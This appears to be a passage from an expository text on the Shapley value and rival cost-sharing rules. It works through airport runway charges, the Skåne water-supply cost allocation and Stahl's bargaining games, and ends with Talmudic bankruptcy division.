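They tested the model on Birmingham's investment and pricing in 1968–69, and believed it was the largest numerical application of game theory to that date. AirportProblems' *Birmingham Airport data* (2025), the documentation for a software package that reproduces their figures, lists 13,572 take-offs and landings by eleven types of aircraft. For each type it gives the number of movements, the average fee, the maintenance cost per movement, an assumed capital cost for the runway, an estimated cost of diverting the aircraft elsewhere and an average benefit from using Birmingham. The package's worked example divides the runway's capital cost stretch by stretch, then adds each type's maintenance cost.

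If every movement is a player, the number of possible coalitions has more than 4,000 digits. But calculating the Shapley value requires only eleven runway costs and eleven counts of movements, because the cost of any coalition is one of those eleven costs.

A large majority of airports worldwide set landing charges in direct proportion to an aircraft's weight, according to an analysis by the engineering consultancy Jacobs (2025) at the request of Heathrow, which itself charges by noise. Under a weight tariff, two aircraft of the same weight pay the same however many others use the airport. Under the stretch rule, the charge also depends on traffic, and it rises steeply for the largest aircraft if only a few of them share the last stretch.

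### Costs that an engineer can estimate

Only one runway exists, so the costs of 12 and 18 in the three-landing example are counterfactual worths. They are unusually easy to estimate because a shorter runway is the same kind of structure, built at the same local prices. The airlines could have an engineer do this without first agreeing on anything about fairness.

The charges also change little when a cost estimate is slightly wrong. If the shortest runway would really cost 13.2, a tenth more than the engineer's estimate of 12, and the total is still 24, the correct charges are 4.40, 6.80 and 12.80 instead of 4, 7 and 13. *Airport interval games and their Shapley value* (Alparslan, Branzei and Tijs, 2009) gives a version of the Baker–Thompson rule that uses ranges directly when the cost of a runway is known only as a range.

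This agreement depends on spare capacity. If landing slots were scarce, one aircraft's landing would displace another's, and a coalition's cost would include the value of the lost landings as well as the cost of building the runway. The airlines would have good reason to dispute any estimate of that value.

### Why no group would build its own runway

The charges of 4, 7 and 13 lie in the core. For example, the charges for the small and medium landings total 11, while a runway built for only those two would cost 18. Shapley charges lie in the core for every shared runway, because any group of landings is charged only for the stretches it needs, and at most their full cost.

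In 1971, Lloyd Shapley published a more general argument that covers many other shared costs. It applies whenever a newcomer adds no more to the cost of a large group than to the cost of any smaller group inside it. Cost games with this property are called *concave*, and the corresponding games about earnings are called *convex*. The runway game is concave. For example, the large landing adds 24 to the cost when it is the only one, 12 when the small landing is already included, and 6 when the medium one is.

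If players arrive in any order and each pays what it adds to the cost of those before it, no group pays more than its stand-alone cost. Each member pays at most what it would add if only the group's members arrived, in the same order, and those amounts sum to the group's stand-alone cost. The Shapley value averages each player's payment over all arrival orders, so it also charges no group more than its stand-alone cost.

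Charges that look reasonable can fail the same test. Suppose ten landings each need a runway costing 12, one needs a runway costing 24, and the airport charges in proportion to those costs. Each small landing pays 2 and the large one pays 4, so the ten small landings together pay 20, although a runway of their own would cost 12. Splitting the cost stretch by stretch charges each small landing about 1.09, or 10.91 in total, and the large one 13.09.

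Being in the core is still a weak reason to choose a division, because several rival rules also produce divisions in the core. With one landing of each kind, every division in this table is in the core.

| Rule | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each stretch among its users | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Equal charges | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| In proportion to stand-alone cost | 5.33 | 8 | 10.67 |
| Equal savings compared with going alone | 2 | 8 | 14 |

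The best reason for preferring the stretch rule is marginality. If all three landings needed only the shortest runway, every rule in the table would charge them 4 each. When the other two need more, equal charges raise the small landing's bill to 8 and equal savings cut it to 2, although it still uses the same concrete. The three landings would pay 54 separately, so sharing saves them 30. One could defend equal savings by regarding that 30 as a joint achievement that belongs equally to all three. Anyone who takes that view will reject the idea that a landing's charge should depend only on the concrete it uses.

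### Irrigation ditches and other branching lines

A ditch that carries water from a stream past a row of farms has the same cost structure as a runway. The nearest farm needs only the first section, and the farthest needs the whole ditch. Real ditches also branch. *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games* (Márkus, Pintér and Radványi, 2026) gives an example with two branches. One is a section costing 12 that serves only the first farm. The other has a section costing 5 that reaches the second farm and a section costing 8 that continues to the third. If the farms that use each section split its cost equally, they pay 12, 2.50 and 10.50.

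They proved that this is the Shapley value for every branching layout and that it always lies in the core. They also proved that Shapley's axioms and Young's each determine the rule uniquely when applied only to costs on one fixed layout. This needed its own proof because axioms that determine a rule across all games may allow other rules within a smaller class. For example, Shapley's axioms are enough for games in which adding members never lowers a coalition's worth, but not for games in which adding members always raises it. Ranchers on one ditch can therefore justify the rule from conditions about their own ditch.

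Thomson cites work by the economists David Aadland and Van Kolpin, who studied irrigation ditches in Montana and described this rule as standard for sharing costs among ranchers. In a later survey of a large number of ditches, they tried to predict which of several rules ranchers would adopt. They think the rules differ mainly in whether a rancher's payment depends on costs farther downstream. Ranchers with nearly the same problem have chosen different rules, which suggests that marginality is attractive but does not always decide the choice.

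The airport game needs a small adjustment for railways, because trains wear out the track. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Transportation Problems*, a set of slides on charging train operators, treats track construction as an airport game and handles maintenance separately, since its cost depends on the number of trains. Because the Shapley value is linear, each operator's total charge is the sum of the two.

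### Who the players are, and what they can afford

People who accept the axioms and the engineer's figures can still disagree about who the players are. With two small landings, one medium and one large, the small aircraft pay 6 in total if each landing is a player and 4 if each aircraft type is. If types are the players, a type that lands ten thousand times a year pays the same share of the first stretch as one that lands twice, which few people would call fair. Charging by landing avoids this, but it makes frequent users pay more for a runway whose construction cost does not depend on how often they land.

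A third possibility is to treat airlines as the players. Suppose one airline operates both small landings and the medium one, and another operates the large one. Each airline pays 12 if the players are landings, but the first pays 9 and the second 15 if the players are airlines. Vasquez-Brage, van den Nouweland and Garcia-Jurado (1997), in *Owen's Coalitional Value and Aircraft Landing Fees*, studied a rule that divides the cost among airlines first and then among each airline's aircraft. Thomson reports that airlines gain by merging under that rule, even though a merger does not change the runway.

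Ability to pay is harder to set aside. Two ranchers may need the same length of ditch while one irrigates far more land, and Thomson accepts that there can be good reasons to charge them differently. One method is to give the users weights and split the cost of each stretch in proportion to them, but choosing the weights is difficult. With weights of 10, 4 and 1 for the small, medium and large landings, the charges come out at 8 each, the same as equal division. Thomson also reports a proof by Maurice Koster and colleagues that varying the weights produces every division in the core, meaning every division that no group would gain by leaving. Whoever sets the weights can therefore justify any of these divisions.

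Another method is to include the value of each landing in the worth function, so that a coalition's worth is the highest profit it could make. If every landing were valuable enough to justify its own runway, then by linearity each operator would keep the value of its landing and pay the same charge as before. Littlechild and Owen (1976), in *A further note on the nucleolus of the "airport game"*, proved similarly that the nucleolus fees do not depend on the users' revenues.

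Whether the worth function counts costs or profits matters when a landing is worth less than its charge. Suppose the large landing is worth 12 to its operator and the other two are worth 30 each. If the function counts costs, the large landing is charged 13, so the large aircraft stays away. The other two then need a runway costing 18, for which they pay 6 and 12. Serving the large aircraft would add only 6 to that cost, half of what its landing is worth. If the function counts profits, the Shapley charges are 6 for the small landing, 9 for the medium and 9 for the large. The large aircraft then lands, the medium one pays 3 less than it would without the large one, and the small one pays the same.

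The Shapley value can take account of ability to pay, but only with a new set of counterfactual worths. An airline that claimed its landing was worth 12 when it was worth 30 would cut its charge from 13 to 9. The Birmingham data do include estimates of what a landing was worth to each type of aircraft, but an airline can dispute such an estimate far more easily than the cost of a section of runway.

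## Water for southern Sweden

The Shapley value never charges a group of aircraft more than a runway of its own would cost, but it can charge a group of towns more than a separate water supply would, because the cost of connecting one more town can rise as the group grows. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, found a case of this overcharging in Skåne, the southernmost region of Sweden, when they compared seven ways of dividing the cost of a joint supply.

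Towns in western Skåne drew most of their water from the ground and from two lakes, Vombsjön and Ringsjön. In 1966 Malmö, Lund, Helsingborg, Landskrona and Eslöv formed a company called Sydvatten to build and jointly pay for an 80-kilometre tunnel from a larger lake, Bolmen. Seven more municipalities joined in the 1970s (Persson and Johansson 2010, *Driving forces behind organisational changes in water supply in south Sweden 1950–2010*). The project's viability depended on how many municipalities joined, which depended on what each would have to pay.

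Young and colleagues left the tunnel out of their cost estimates because nobody expected water from it before the late 1980s. They took the demand for 1980 that planners had forecast in 1970 and worked out the cheapest way to meet it from the two lakes and local groundwater.

### Sixty-three water systems on paper

Eighteen municipalities can form 262,143 coalitions, far too many to cost one by one. Young and colleagues used existing pipelines, geography and past cooperation to merge the municipalities into six groups, which can form only 63 coalitions. For each coalition, they estimated the cost of the cheapest supply using standard formulas for pipes, pumps, electricity and water treatment.

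The letters in the table stand for the main town in each group: Ängelholm, Helsingborg, Kävlinge, Lund, Malmö and Trelleborg. Costs are in millions of kronor. "Added last" is the increase in total cost when the group joins the other five.

| Group | People (thousands) | Alone | Added last | By population | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0 | 21.95 | 17.36 | 10.13 | 20.01 | 20.35 |
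| H | 176.3 | 17.08 | 9.85 | 21.00 | 10.71 | 12.06 |
| K | 26.8 | 10.91 | 0.82 | 3.19 | 6.61 | 5.00 |
| L | 69.0 | 15.88 | 6.40 | 8.22 | 10.37 | 8.61 |
| M | 287.3 | 20.81 | 12.89 | 34.22 | 16.94 | 18.32 |
| T | 59.5 | 21.98 | 14.06 | 7.07 | 19.18 | 19.49 |
| Total | 703.9 | 108.61 | 61.38 | 83.82 | 83.82 | 83.82 |

Six separate systems would cost 108.61 million kronor and a joint one 83.82 million, so cooperation would save 24.79 million. H and M have the cheapest water because they own the two lake systems. Lund lies close to both lakes but owns neither, and on its own it would pay about three times as much per cubic metre as M. Ringsjön, which belongs to H, has more spare capacity than Vombsjön. H therefore has more to offer its partners than M, and the Shapley value gives H a saving of 6.37 million, against 3.87 million for M.

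These counterfactual worths are less certain than the cost of a shorter runway. Nobody had built 62 of the 63 systems, the demand figures were forecasts, and the treatment costs were rough estimates. Young and colleagues also had to decide which costs to count. Every municipality needs local pipes whether or not it cooperates, but local and shared equipment are hard to separate because the pumps a town needs depend on the pressure in the regional network. This choice matters less under the Shapley value. If a group adds the same cost to every coalition it joins, the rule charges that cost to that group alone, so counting it doesn't change the other groups' bills.

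### Three neighbours who could do better alone

H, K and L are neighbours in the middle of the region. Under the Shapley value they pay 10.71, 6.61 and 10.37 million kronor, or 27.69 million together. Their own joint system would cost 27.26 million, so they would save 430,000 kronor by leaving, which puts the Shapley division outside the core. No other coalition would save by leaving. The core is not empty, since it contains the nucleolus in the table.

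Runway charges always lie in the core because runway costs are concave, but the Skåne costs are not concave. Adding L to H and K raises the total cost by 4.30 million, while adding it to all five other groups raises it by 6.40 million. This is probably because the first towns to connect to Ringsjön can use its spare capacity, while later ones need new sources or longer pipes.

The averaging also gives very little weight to the trio's best alternative. H, K and L are the first three to arrive in one of every twenty orders, and each of them comes third in a third of those orders, so the figure of 27.26 million has a weight of one sixtieth in each member's bill. In the core, the trio's combined bill cannot exceed that figure.

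Young and colleagues give a reason to take the trio's complaint seriously, even though an arbiter might ignore a threat to leave. The other three groups, A, M and T, pay 56.13 million kronor under the Shapley value, but adding them to the trio's system costs 56.56 million. They pay 430,000 kronor less than they add, which is exactly what the trio overpays. Because the total is fixed, a coalition pays more than it would alone if and only if everyone else pays less than the cost they add. The core can therefore be defined by requiring either that no coalition pays more than it would alone or that every coalition pays at least the cost it adds. The first condition concerns people's reasons to cooperate. The second forbids one group from subsidising another, and Young and colleagues regard it as a principle of fairness that applies even where the law compels everyone to take part.

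A defender of the Shapley value can reply that "what A, M and T add" depends on treating H, K and L as if they had been there first. If A, M and T had been there first, H, K and L would have added only 22.46 million. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders of joining and gives none of them priority. This explains why H, K and L pay more than 22.46 million, but it is a less convincing reason for them to pay more than 27.26 million, their cost of supplying themselves without the others. Still, the overcharge is 1.6 percent of that cost, and the forecasts could easily have been wrong by more.

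### How the nucleolus handles complaints

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the main rival to the Shapley value for problems like this. It is based on each coalition's complaint, which is the coalition's bill minus what it would pay alone, so a coalition that saves money has a negative complaint. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible. If several divisions tie, it is the one among them with the smallest second-largest complaint, and so on until one division remains. Whenever the core is not empty, it contains the nucleolus.

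In Skåne, most of the calculation depends on three blocs: A alone, the trio H, K and L, and the pair M and T. Separately, the blocs would pay 21.95, 27.26 and 39.41 million, a total of 88.62 million, which is 4.80 million more than the joint system costs. However the joint bill is split, the blocs' savings add up to 4.80 million, so the bloc that saves least can save at most 1.60 million. The nucleolus gives each bloc exactly that saving. The later steps divide the bills within the trio and the pair. M and T, for example, each pay 2.49 million less than they would alone.

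This division gives the trio no reason to leave, but its fairness is open to question. It gives A, with 85,000 people, the same saving as the trio, with 272,100. It also depends on a few tight constraints, and many of the other cost estimates could change without affecting anyone's bill, whereas the Shapley value takes account of all 63 estimates.

Young and colleagues also tested two variants of the nucleolus. The *weak nucleolus* measures complaints per member, so a coalition of three needs three times the saving of a single group to be equally satisfied. It violates the null-player property because it can give savings to a participant who contributes nothing to them. The *proportional nucleolus* measures each complaint relative to what the coalition could save by itself. Both variants give an allocation in the core whenever one exists, and Young and colleagues thought the proportional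 nucleolus deserved serious consideration for water projects.

They were harsher on *separable costs–remaining benefits*, a method that US agencies used for multipurpose reservoirs. Each participant first pays the cost it adds when it joins last. The participants then divide the remaining cost in proportion to the gap between that amount and what each would be willing to pay, which here is its stand-alone cost. The method takes account of individual groups but not coalitions, and it would charge H, K and L 29.80 million, 2.54 million more than their own system would cost.

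### Who pays for an overrun

Public works often cost more than planned, and participants usually agree on a rule before they know the final bill. Young and colleagues therefore raised the cost of the full system by 4 million kronor, to 87.82 million, and left the costs of all smaller coalitions unchanged. They were thinking of expensive components that only the full group would build, such as a long transfer from another river basin. The cost of the Bolmen tunnel had already risen well above its estimate.

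They proposed a simple test, *monotonicity in total cost*, which requires that nobody pay less than before if the total rises. The table gives the change in each group's bill, in millions of kronor.

| Rule | A | H | K | L | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.64 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Nucleolus | 0.41 | 1.19 | **−0.49** | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
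| Proportional nucleolus | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The Shapley value splits the 4 million overrun equally, adding 0.67 million to each group's bill whatever its size. By linearity, we can treat the overrun as a separate venture that costs 4 million if all six groups take part and nothing otherwise. The groups are interchangeable in that venture, so symmetry and efficiency give each a sixth of the cost.

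This comes to about 25 kronor per resident for K and little more than 2 kronor for M. Young and colleagues ask why participants with very different stakes should share unforeseen costs equally. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980) made the point more strongly in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, an earlier version of the study. The weak nucleolus also divides overruns equally, and they called it "unacceptable" that a tiny participant could owe as much as its giant neighbours.

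The equal split assumes that only the cost of the full system rises. The whole overrun would then disappear if any one group stayed out, even K with its 26,800 people, so the six groups are equally responsible for it. If construction prices had instead risen by the same percentage everywhere, every bill would rise by 4.8 percent, because linearity also covers changes of scale. K would pay 0.32 million more and A 0.95 million more. If the extra cost had come from a pipe that only M and T needed, they would pay 2 million each and the others nothing. The Shapley value can divide an overrun sensibly, but only if somebody works out which smaller systems would also have cost more.

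The proportional nucleolus, the alternative that Young and colleagues favoured, does no better by the standard of size. It divides an overrun in proportion to what participants save by cooperating. K saves the most, so it pays 1.20 million, nearly twice as much as under the Shapley value. That is about 45 kronor per resident, against about 1 krona in M's municipalities. A participant's stake in a joint project could mean its population, water use, costs or savings, and a division that looks proportionate by one measure may look absurd by another.

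The nucleolus fails the test, because K's bill falls from 5.00 to 4.51 million although the total has risen. With the higher total, H adds 13.85 million to the cost of supplying the other five groups, K adds 4.82 million and L adds 10.40 million. Together they add 29.07 million, but the three could supply themselves for 27.26 million. The overrun has therefore emptied the core, since no division can charge each of the three at least what it adds while charging them together no more than they would pay alone. The nucleolus compromises between these requirements. It raises the bills of H and L by 1.19 million each, and lowers K's bill so that the trio's total does not rise too far above its stand-alone cost.

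### Why no rule can always pass both tests

The weak nucleolus and the proportional nucleolus stay in the core whenever it is not empty, and they never lower a town's bill when only the total cost rises. Over the life of a project, the costs of smaller coalitions also change. A town may discover a new well, or two neighbours may find a cheaper route for a pipe. A stronger condition, *coalitional monotonicity*, covers these cases. It requires that if one coalition's costs fall and no other coalition's costs change, none of its members pay more.

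Young proved in 1985, in the article that also derives the Shapley value from marginality, that no rule that always picks from the core satisfies this condition when there are five or more players. The 1998 proof mentioned with the axioms lowered the minimum to four players. An example with five players and shared earnings is enough to show the conflict.

| Coalition | Worth before | Worth after |
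|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | **12** |
| All five | 11 | **12** |

Any other coalition is worth as much as the most valuable listed coalition inside it, or nothing if it contains none. Each player belongs to exactly three of the first five coalitions in the table, so adding up what those five coalitions receive counts every player's share three times. Before the change, the shares total 11, so this sum is 33. The worths of the five coalitions also add up to 33, so a division that gives no coalition less than its worth must give each of the five exactly its worth. The only division that does this gives players 1 to 5 the amounts 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1.

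After the change, both sums are 36, and the core again contains only one division, which gives the players 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Players 2 and 4 each get 1 less than before, even though they belong to both of the coalitions that became more valuable. Any rule that always picks from the core must produce these losses, because the core contains no other division before or after the change.

The Shapley value passes the stronger test because, when a coalition's worth rises, only its members' marginal contributions to it rise. In the example, the four members of the improved coalition each gain 0.35 and player 3 loses 0.40. But the Shapley division is outside the core both before and after the change.

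Young and colleagues, writing before the theorem, gave priority to the core. They argued that the purpose of an equitable division is to encourage the participants to cooperate, so a reasonable test is whether they would agree to it in principle. On this view, a rule that drives away the groups a project needs has failed, even if it would have responded smoothly to later changes. People who put monotonicity first can answer that the threat to leave matters mainly before construction. Once the pipes are laid, H, K and L cannot cheaply go back to a system of their own, but costs will keep changing for decades. A council has a reason to hide its improvements, or not to make them, if they can raise its bill.

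Both arguments are good. The case for the core is stronger while the towns are deciding whether to build, and the case for monotonicity gets stronger once they have committed. Compromise is also possible, because the theorem guarantees a conflict only for some sets of costs, and many actual projects may never have such costs. Towns that worry only about overruns in the total cost can use a rule that stays in the core and never lowers any town's charge when the total rises, as two variants of the nucleolus do.

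### Planners and scientists play the game

The Skåne study was carried out at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Stahl, a colleague there, wanted to know what divisions people would reach by themselves. *A Gaming Experiment on Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Stahl 1980) describes a game that six Swedish planners played in Malmö in November 1979. Most worked on municipal water supply, and five worked in Skåne. Each drew one of the six groups by lot and received the full table of coalition costs, with one krona standing for a million. Players could keep whatever they saved compared with going alone.

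M and T reached a deal after three minutes and split their savings equally. H, K and L took eight minutes and used a calculator. H proposed equal payments of about 9 kronor, which K resisted because it would have saved less than 2 kronor. They also rejected an equal split of the savings, then divided the cost in proportion to what each would have paid alone, so H paid 10.53 kronor, K 6.82 and L 9.91.

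A then tried to join the trio, which was not interested because the four would have saved only 0.26 million kronor more between them. One player remarked that in reality three municipalities would never take in a fourth for so small a gain, because "a larger group is always troublesome". The game ended with A on its own and 4.80 million kronor in notional savings unclaimed. The players had formed exactly the three blocs that determine the nucleolus, including the trio that the Shapley value overcharges.

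Even so, of the five methods Stahl compared, the Shapley value came closest to the payments the planners agreed on. The sum of squared differences was 10.0 for the Shapley value, 11.3 for the nucleolus, and between 21 and 28 for the others. This is thin support because the methods divide the cost of a system that all six groups share, and the planners never agreed to such a system. After the game, Stahl used the players' comments to estimate what a full agreement would have looked like. The Shapley value did best on two of three measures, and the nucleolus on the third.

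Stahl (1981), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*, reports three further games with young scientists at IIASA, who first heard a lecture of about an hour on the competing methods. In two of the games, each player also had a one-page "consultant's report" that argued for a method favourable to their group. The players glanced at the reports but, as far as Stahl could tell, did not use them in negotiating. All three games ended in full agreement after 59 to 79 minutes, with divisions in the core. The divisions in the four earlier games, which included one with regional planners in Tuscany and two with Swedish doctoral students, had all been outside the core.

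Stahl suspected that the lecture explained the difference, especially the idea that each participant should pay at least the cost it adds. This is easy to check for one group but much harder for every coalition, and Stahl proposed giving negotiators a simple table of the least and the most each should pay. Among the methods, the Shapley value came closest to the outcome in two of the games and the nucleolus in the third. But the best predictor overall was Stahl's estimate of how the Swedish planners would have divided the full cost.

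Bargaining position also mattered. In one game, the other five groups had made their deals before A joined, and A pointed out that it was the only player who could block a full agreement alone. It obtained 3.3 million of the remaining 4.8 million in savings. The Shapley value does not depend on the order in which players actually join, which is one of its attractions.

The third game tested how players would handle a cost overrun. They had to agree on how to divide totals of 83.82 million and 87.82 million before they knew which would apply. At the higher total, A paid 1.2 million more and each of the other groups paid 0.56 million more. Five groups of very different sizes accepted equal increases, which is close to the treatment that Young and colleagues had questioned. The players also agreed on a division of the higher total although the core was empty. The five groups other than H did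 not drop it, though doing so would have saved them 2.45 million.

Stahl acknowledged that seven games with small stakes cannot support strong conclusions. In the game with the Swedish planners, the players also received no figures for population or water use, which would have mattered a great deal in real negotiations.

### What the municipalities chose

Sydvatten's members actually divided costs in proportion to population. Applied to the study's cost table, this rule charges H 21.00 million and M 34.22 million, although H could supply itself for 17.08 million and M for 20.81 million. It also charges A and T much less than they add to the total cost. Judged by the core, the rule is far worse than the Shapley value, and Stahl found that it was the worst predictor in every game.

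Young and colleagues were not surprised that the municipalities chose the population rule. The project was a long-term investment, and the more refined rules needed information about future demand and the best system size, which was unreliable or did not exist. Population figures were easy to obtain and hard to dispute. In the 1980 version, they add that too little information was available for a more equitable approach. They concluded that no single method is best, and that a simple proportional rule may be preferable to a sophisticated one if people accept the criterion and trust the numbers. By 1982, though, higher costs, slower growth in demand and better estimates of local water had put the population rule in question.

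The population rule also has a claim to fairness apart from its simplicity. In the study's figures, it charges every resident of the region 119 kronor. The Shapley value charges about 59 kronor per resident in M and about 322 in T, mainly because Malmö's group owns a lake system and Trelleborg's lies far from both lakes. People who think tap water should cost the same wherever they live will see the Shapley division as charging them for their location, while those who think Malmö is entitled to the benefit of its own waterworks will see the population rule as a transfer from Malmö to its neighbours. As with the landlord's cornfield, the cost table is not enough to settle this, because it takes the ownership of the lake systems for granted.

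Malmö and Helsingborg helped found Sydvatten, which still exists. This is some evidence that towns will accept a division of costs outside the core, although the study's costs are for a different system from the tunnel the towns were paying for. According to Sydvatten's *Strategisk plan 2026* (2026), the company has 17 owner municipalities and is committed to promoting cooperation in solidarity among them. Solidarity is closer to equal charges per resident than to payment for what each town adds, but it does not set a formula for dividing costs.

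Most Swedish municipalities have avoided the problem by running their own water supply. *Cost-Benefit Analysis for Supporting Intermunicipal Decisions on Drinking Water Supply* (Sjöstrand, Lindhe and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 65 percent of the 290 municipalities do so within their own borders, while the rest cooperate in various forms. A government inquiry has recommended more cooperation, partly because of ageing pipes and climate change. Some municipalities cooperate without merging their services. Malmö, Lund, Burlöv, Eslöv, Lomma and Svedala belong to a joint water and sewage body whose statutes (Svedala kommun, *Förbundsordning för VA-samverkan mellan Lund, Malmö, Burlöv, Eslöv, Lomma och Svedala*) require it to coordinate as far as it can while each municipality remains its own service area.

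## A bankrupt estate and rival rules of fair division

The creditors of a bankrupt debtor all depend on the same money, whereas a town that dislikes its share of a joint water bill can keep its own waterworks. Suppose three people lent $100, $200 and $300 to someone who died leaving less than the $600 owed. Nobody disputes the loans, but the creditors must decide how to divide the estate, and there are no construction costs on which to base the shares.

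The formal study of such problems began in earnest with Barry O'Neill, according to a survey by Thomson (2014), *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*. In *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill 1980), which a journal published in 1982, O'Neill turned the problem into a game. A coalition's worth is whatever remains of the estate E after every creditor outside the coalition has received full payment, or zero if nothing remains:

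$$v(S)=\max\Bigl\{0,\;E-\sum_{j\notin S} d_j\Bigr\}$$

Here d_j is the debt to creditor j. If the estate is $200, the middle and large creditors together are worth $100, because that is what remains after the small creditor collects $100. All three together are worth $200. Every other coalition is worth nothing, because the creditors outside it are owed at least $200.

The Shapley value of this game matches the *random arrival rule*, which O'Neill proposed. The creditors queue in random order, each collects in full until the money runs out, and each creditor's share is their average over all possible queues. With $200, the small creditor collects $100 in the two queues where they come first. They get nothing in the other four, because whoever is first takes the whole estate, so their share is $33.33. The middle and large creditors are interchangeable, since neither can collect more than $200,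 so they get $83.33 each.

The two calculations agree because a coalition's worth is whatever remains after the creditors outside it have been paid. When a creditor joins, that worth rises by exactly what the creditor would collect after everyone still outside had collected. If creditors join in the order small, middle, large, each therefore adds what they would collect in a queue ordered large, middle, small. Every queue is the reverse of one joining order, so the averages over all orders are equal.

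The core does not help in judging the result, because it contains every division that gives each creditor between zero and what they are owed. If the creditors outside a coalition receive at most what they are owed, the coalition receives at least what would remain after paying them in full.

### Being paid first or last

O'Neill's worth function is pessimistic because it puts each coalition at the back of the queue. An optimistic function would put it at the front, where it collects all it is owed or the whole estate, whichever is smaller. With $200, the small creditor alone would then be worth $100 and every other coalition $200. The two functions give different worths to six of the seven coalitions, yet they have the same Shapley value, as Yamazaki and Matsui (2025) note in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*. The values match because one averages each creditor's payment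 over all the queues and the other averages over the same queues reversed.

The Shapley value of any game stays the same if we replace each coalition's worth with the amount the full group would lose without it. In Skåne, the Shapley bills would have been the same if the study had started from what each coalition adds to the cost of supplying everyone else. The nucleolus, the division that makes the worst-off coalition's complaint as small as possible, gives $50, $75 and $75 for the $200 estate on the pessimistic figures. On the optimistic figures, it would give the small creditor nothing and the other two $100 each unless the definition of a complaint were also reversed.

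Optimism and pessimism do give different Shapley divisions in some problems. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, discuss people waiting for a machine that handles one job at a time. Suppose each job takes an hour, and one person loses $6 for every hour until their job is done, while another loses $2. Serving the first person first costs $10 in total, and that person should compensate the other for waiting. The Shapley value sets the payment at $1 if each person, acting alone, expects to be served first, and at $3 if each expects to be served last.

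The difference arises because the order of service changes the total. Serving the second person first would cost $14, whereas an estate pays out the same $200 in any order. Atay and Trudeau show that the two approaches are equivalent if the outcome is still the best for everyone together whenever one group acts first in its own interest and the others then act in theirs. Both estates and runways meet this condition.

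Other disputes about the worth of a coalition of creditors do affect the division. Thomson reports Robert Aumann's 2010 proposal that a coalition should be worth only the largest debt owed to any of its members, up to the size of the estate. These worths have the same structure as runway costs, so the Shapley value splits the first $100 of the estate equally among all three creditors, splits the next $100 between the middle and large creditors, and gives the third $100 to the large one. An estate of $300 then yields $33.33, $83.33 and $183.33, compared with $50, $100 and $150 under O'Neill's function. The twelfth-century Talmudic scholar Rabad divided estates in Aumann's way. This method suits rival claims to the same thing, such as a garment that two people say they own, because at most one of the claims can be fully right. It is harder to defend for separate loans, which can all be valid.

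### Three divisions of the same estate

The best-known rival to the Shapley value here comes from the Mishna, the text on which the Talmud comments. The Mishna states how to divide estates of 100, 200 and 300 among these three creditors but gives no general rule. Scholars puzzled over the figures for nearly two thousand years until Aumann and Maschler's *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (1985) showed that each division is the nucleolus of O'Neill's game for that estate.

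| Estate | Rule | Lent $100 | Lent $200 | Lent $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Shapley value | 33.33 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| | Talmudic rule | 33.33 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| | Proportional | 16.67 | 33.33 | 50 |
| $200 | Shapley value | 33.33 | 83.33 | 83.33 |
| | Talmudic rule | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| | Proportional | 33.33 | 66.67 | 100 |
| $300 | Shapley value | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| | Talmudic rule | 50 | 100 | 150 |
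| | Proportional | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Under the Talmudic rule, as Aumann and Maschler reconstruct it, the creditors share a small estate equally until the small creditor has recovered half of their loan. The small creditor then gets nothing more while the others share any additional money equally, until the middle creditor also has half, and so on. If the estate is large enough to give everyone more than half, the rule divides losses in the same way, with creditors sharing the shortfall from full repayment equally until the small creditor has lost half. Aumann and Maschler connect the switch at the halfway point to a Talmudic principle that more than half is like the whole. They suggest that creditors who recover less than half write the loan off and are glad of anything, while those who recover more think about what they have lost.

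All three rules agree at $300 because they are *self-dual*, meaning each divides a shortfall the same way it would divide an estate of that size. When the estate is half the debts, the shortfall equals the estate, so each creditor gets back as much as they lose, which is half their claim.

When the estate is $100, the Shapley value and the Talmudic rule both divide it equally, as must any symmetric rule based on O'Neill's game. Nobody can collect more than $100, so the worth function is the same as if all three creditors had lent $100. Aumann and Maschler find this sensible, since a debt larger than the estate could never be collected in full. But the proportional rule uses the full size of each debt, which the worth function omits. Someone who thinks the largest creditor should get $50 is objecting to the choice of game, which the Shapley axioms do not address.

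### Each rule is unique on its own terms

Each of these three rival rules also has several proofs that it is the only rule satisfying a particular set of axioms, which makes the corresponding proof for the Shapley value less impressive.

Hwang (2015) proves in *Two characterizations of the random arrival rule* that this rule, which is the Shapley value here, is the only one with *balanced compensations*. The property adapts Myerson's condition that any two players would lose the same amount if the other left. In a bankruptcy, a creditor leaves by collecting in full. With $200, if the small creditor collects in full, $100 remains and the middle creditor gets $50, which is $33.33 less than if the small creditor had stayed. If the middle creditor collects first, nothing remains and the small creditor also loses $33.33.

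The Talmudic rule is based on a case in which one person claims all of a garment and another claims half. The second concedes half to the first and they split the contested half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second one quarter. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any estate there is exactly one division in which every pair of creditors splits its combined award in this way. In the $200 case, the small and middle creditors receive $125 between them. The small creditor claims only $100 and so concedes $25, and an equal split of the other $100 gives $50 and $75. The Shapley division lacks this property. The same pair receives $116.67, which the garment rule would split into $50 and $66.67, but the Shapley division gives them $33.33 and $83.33.

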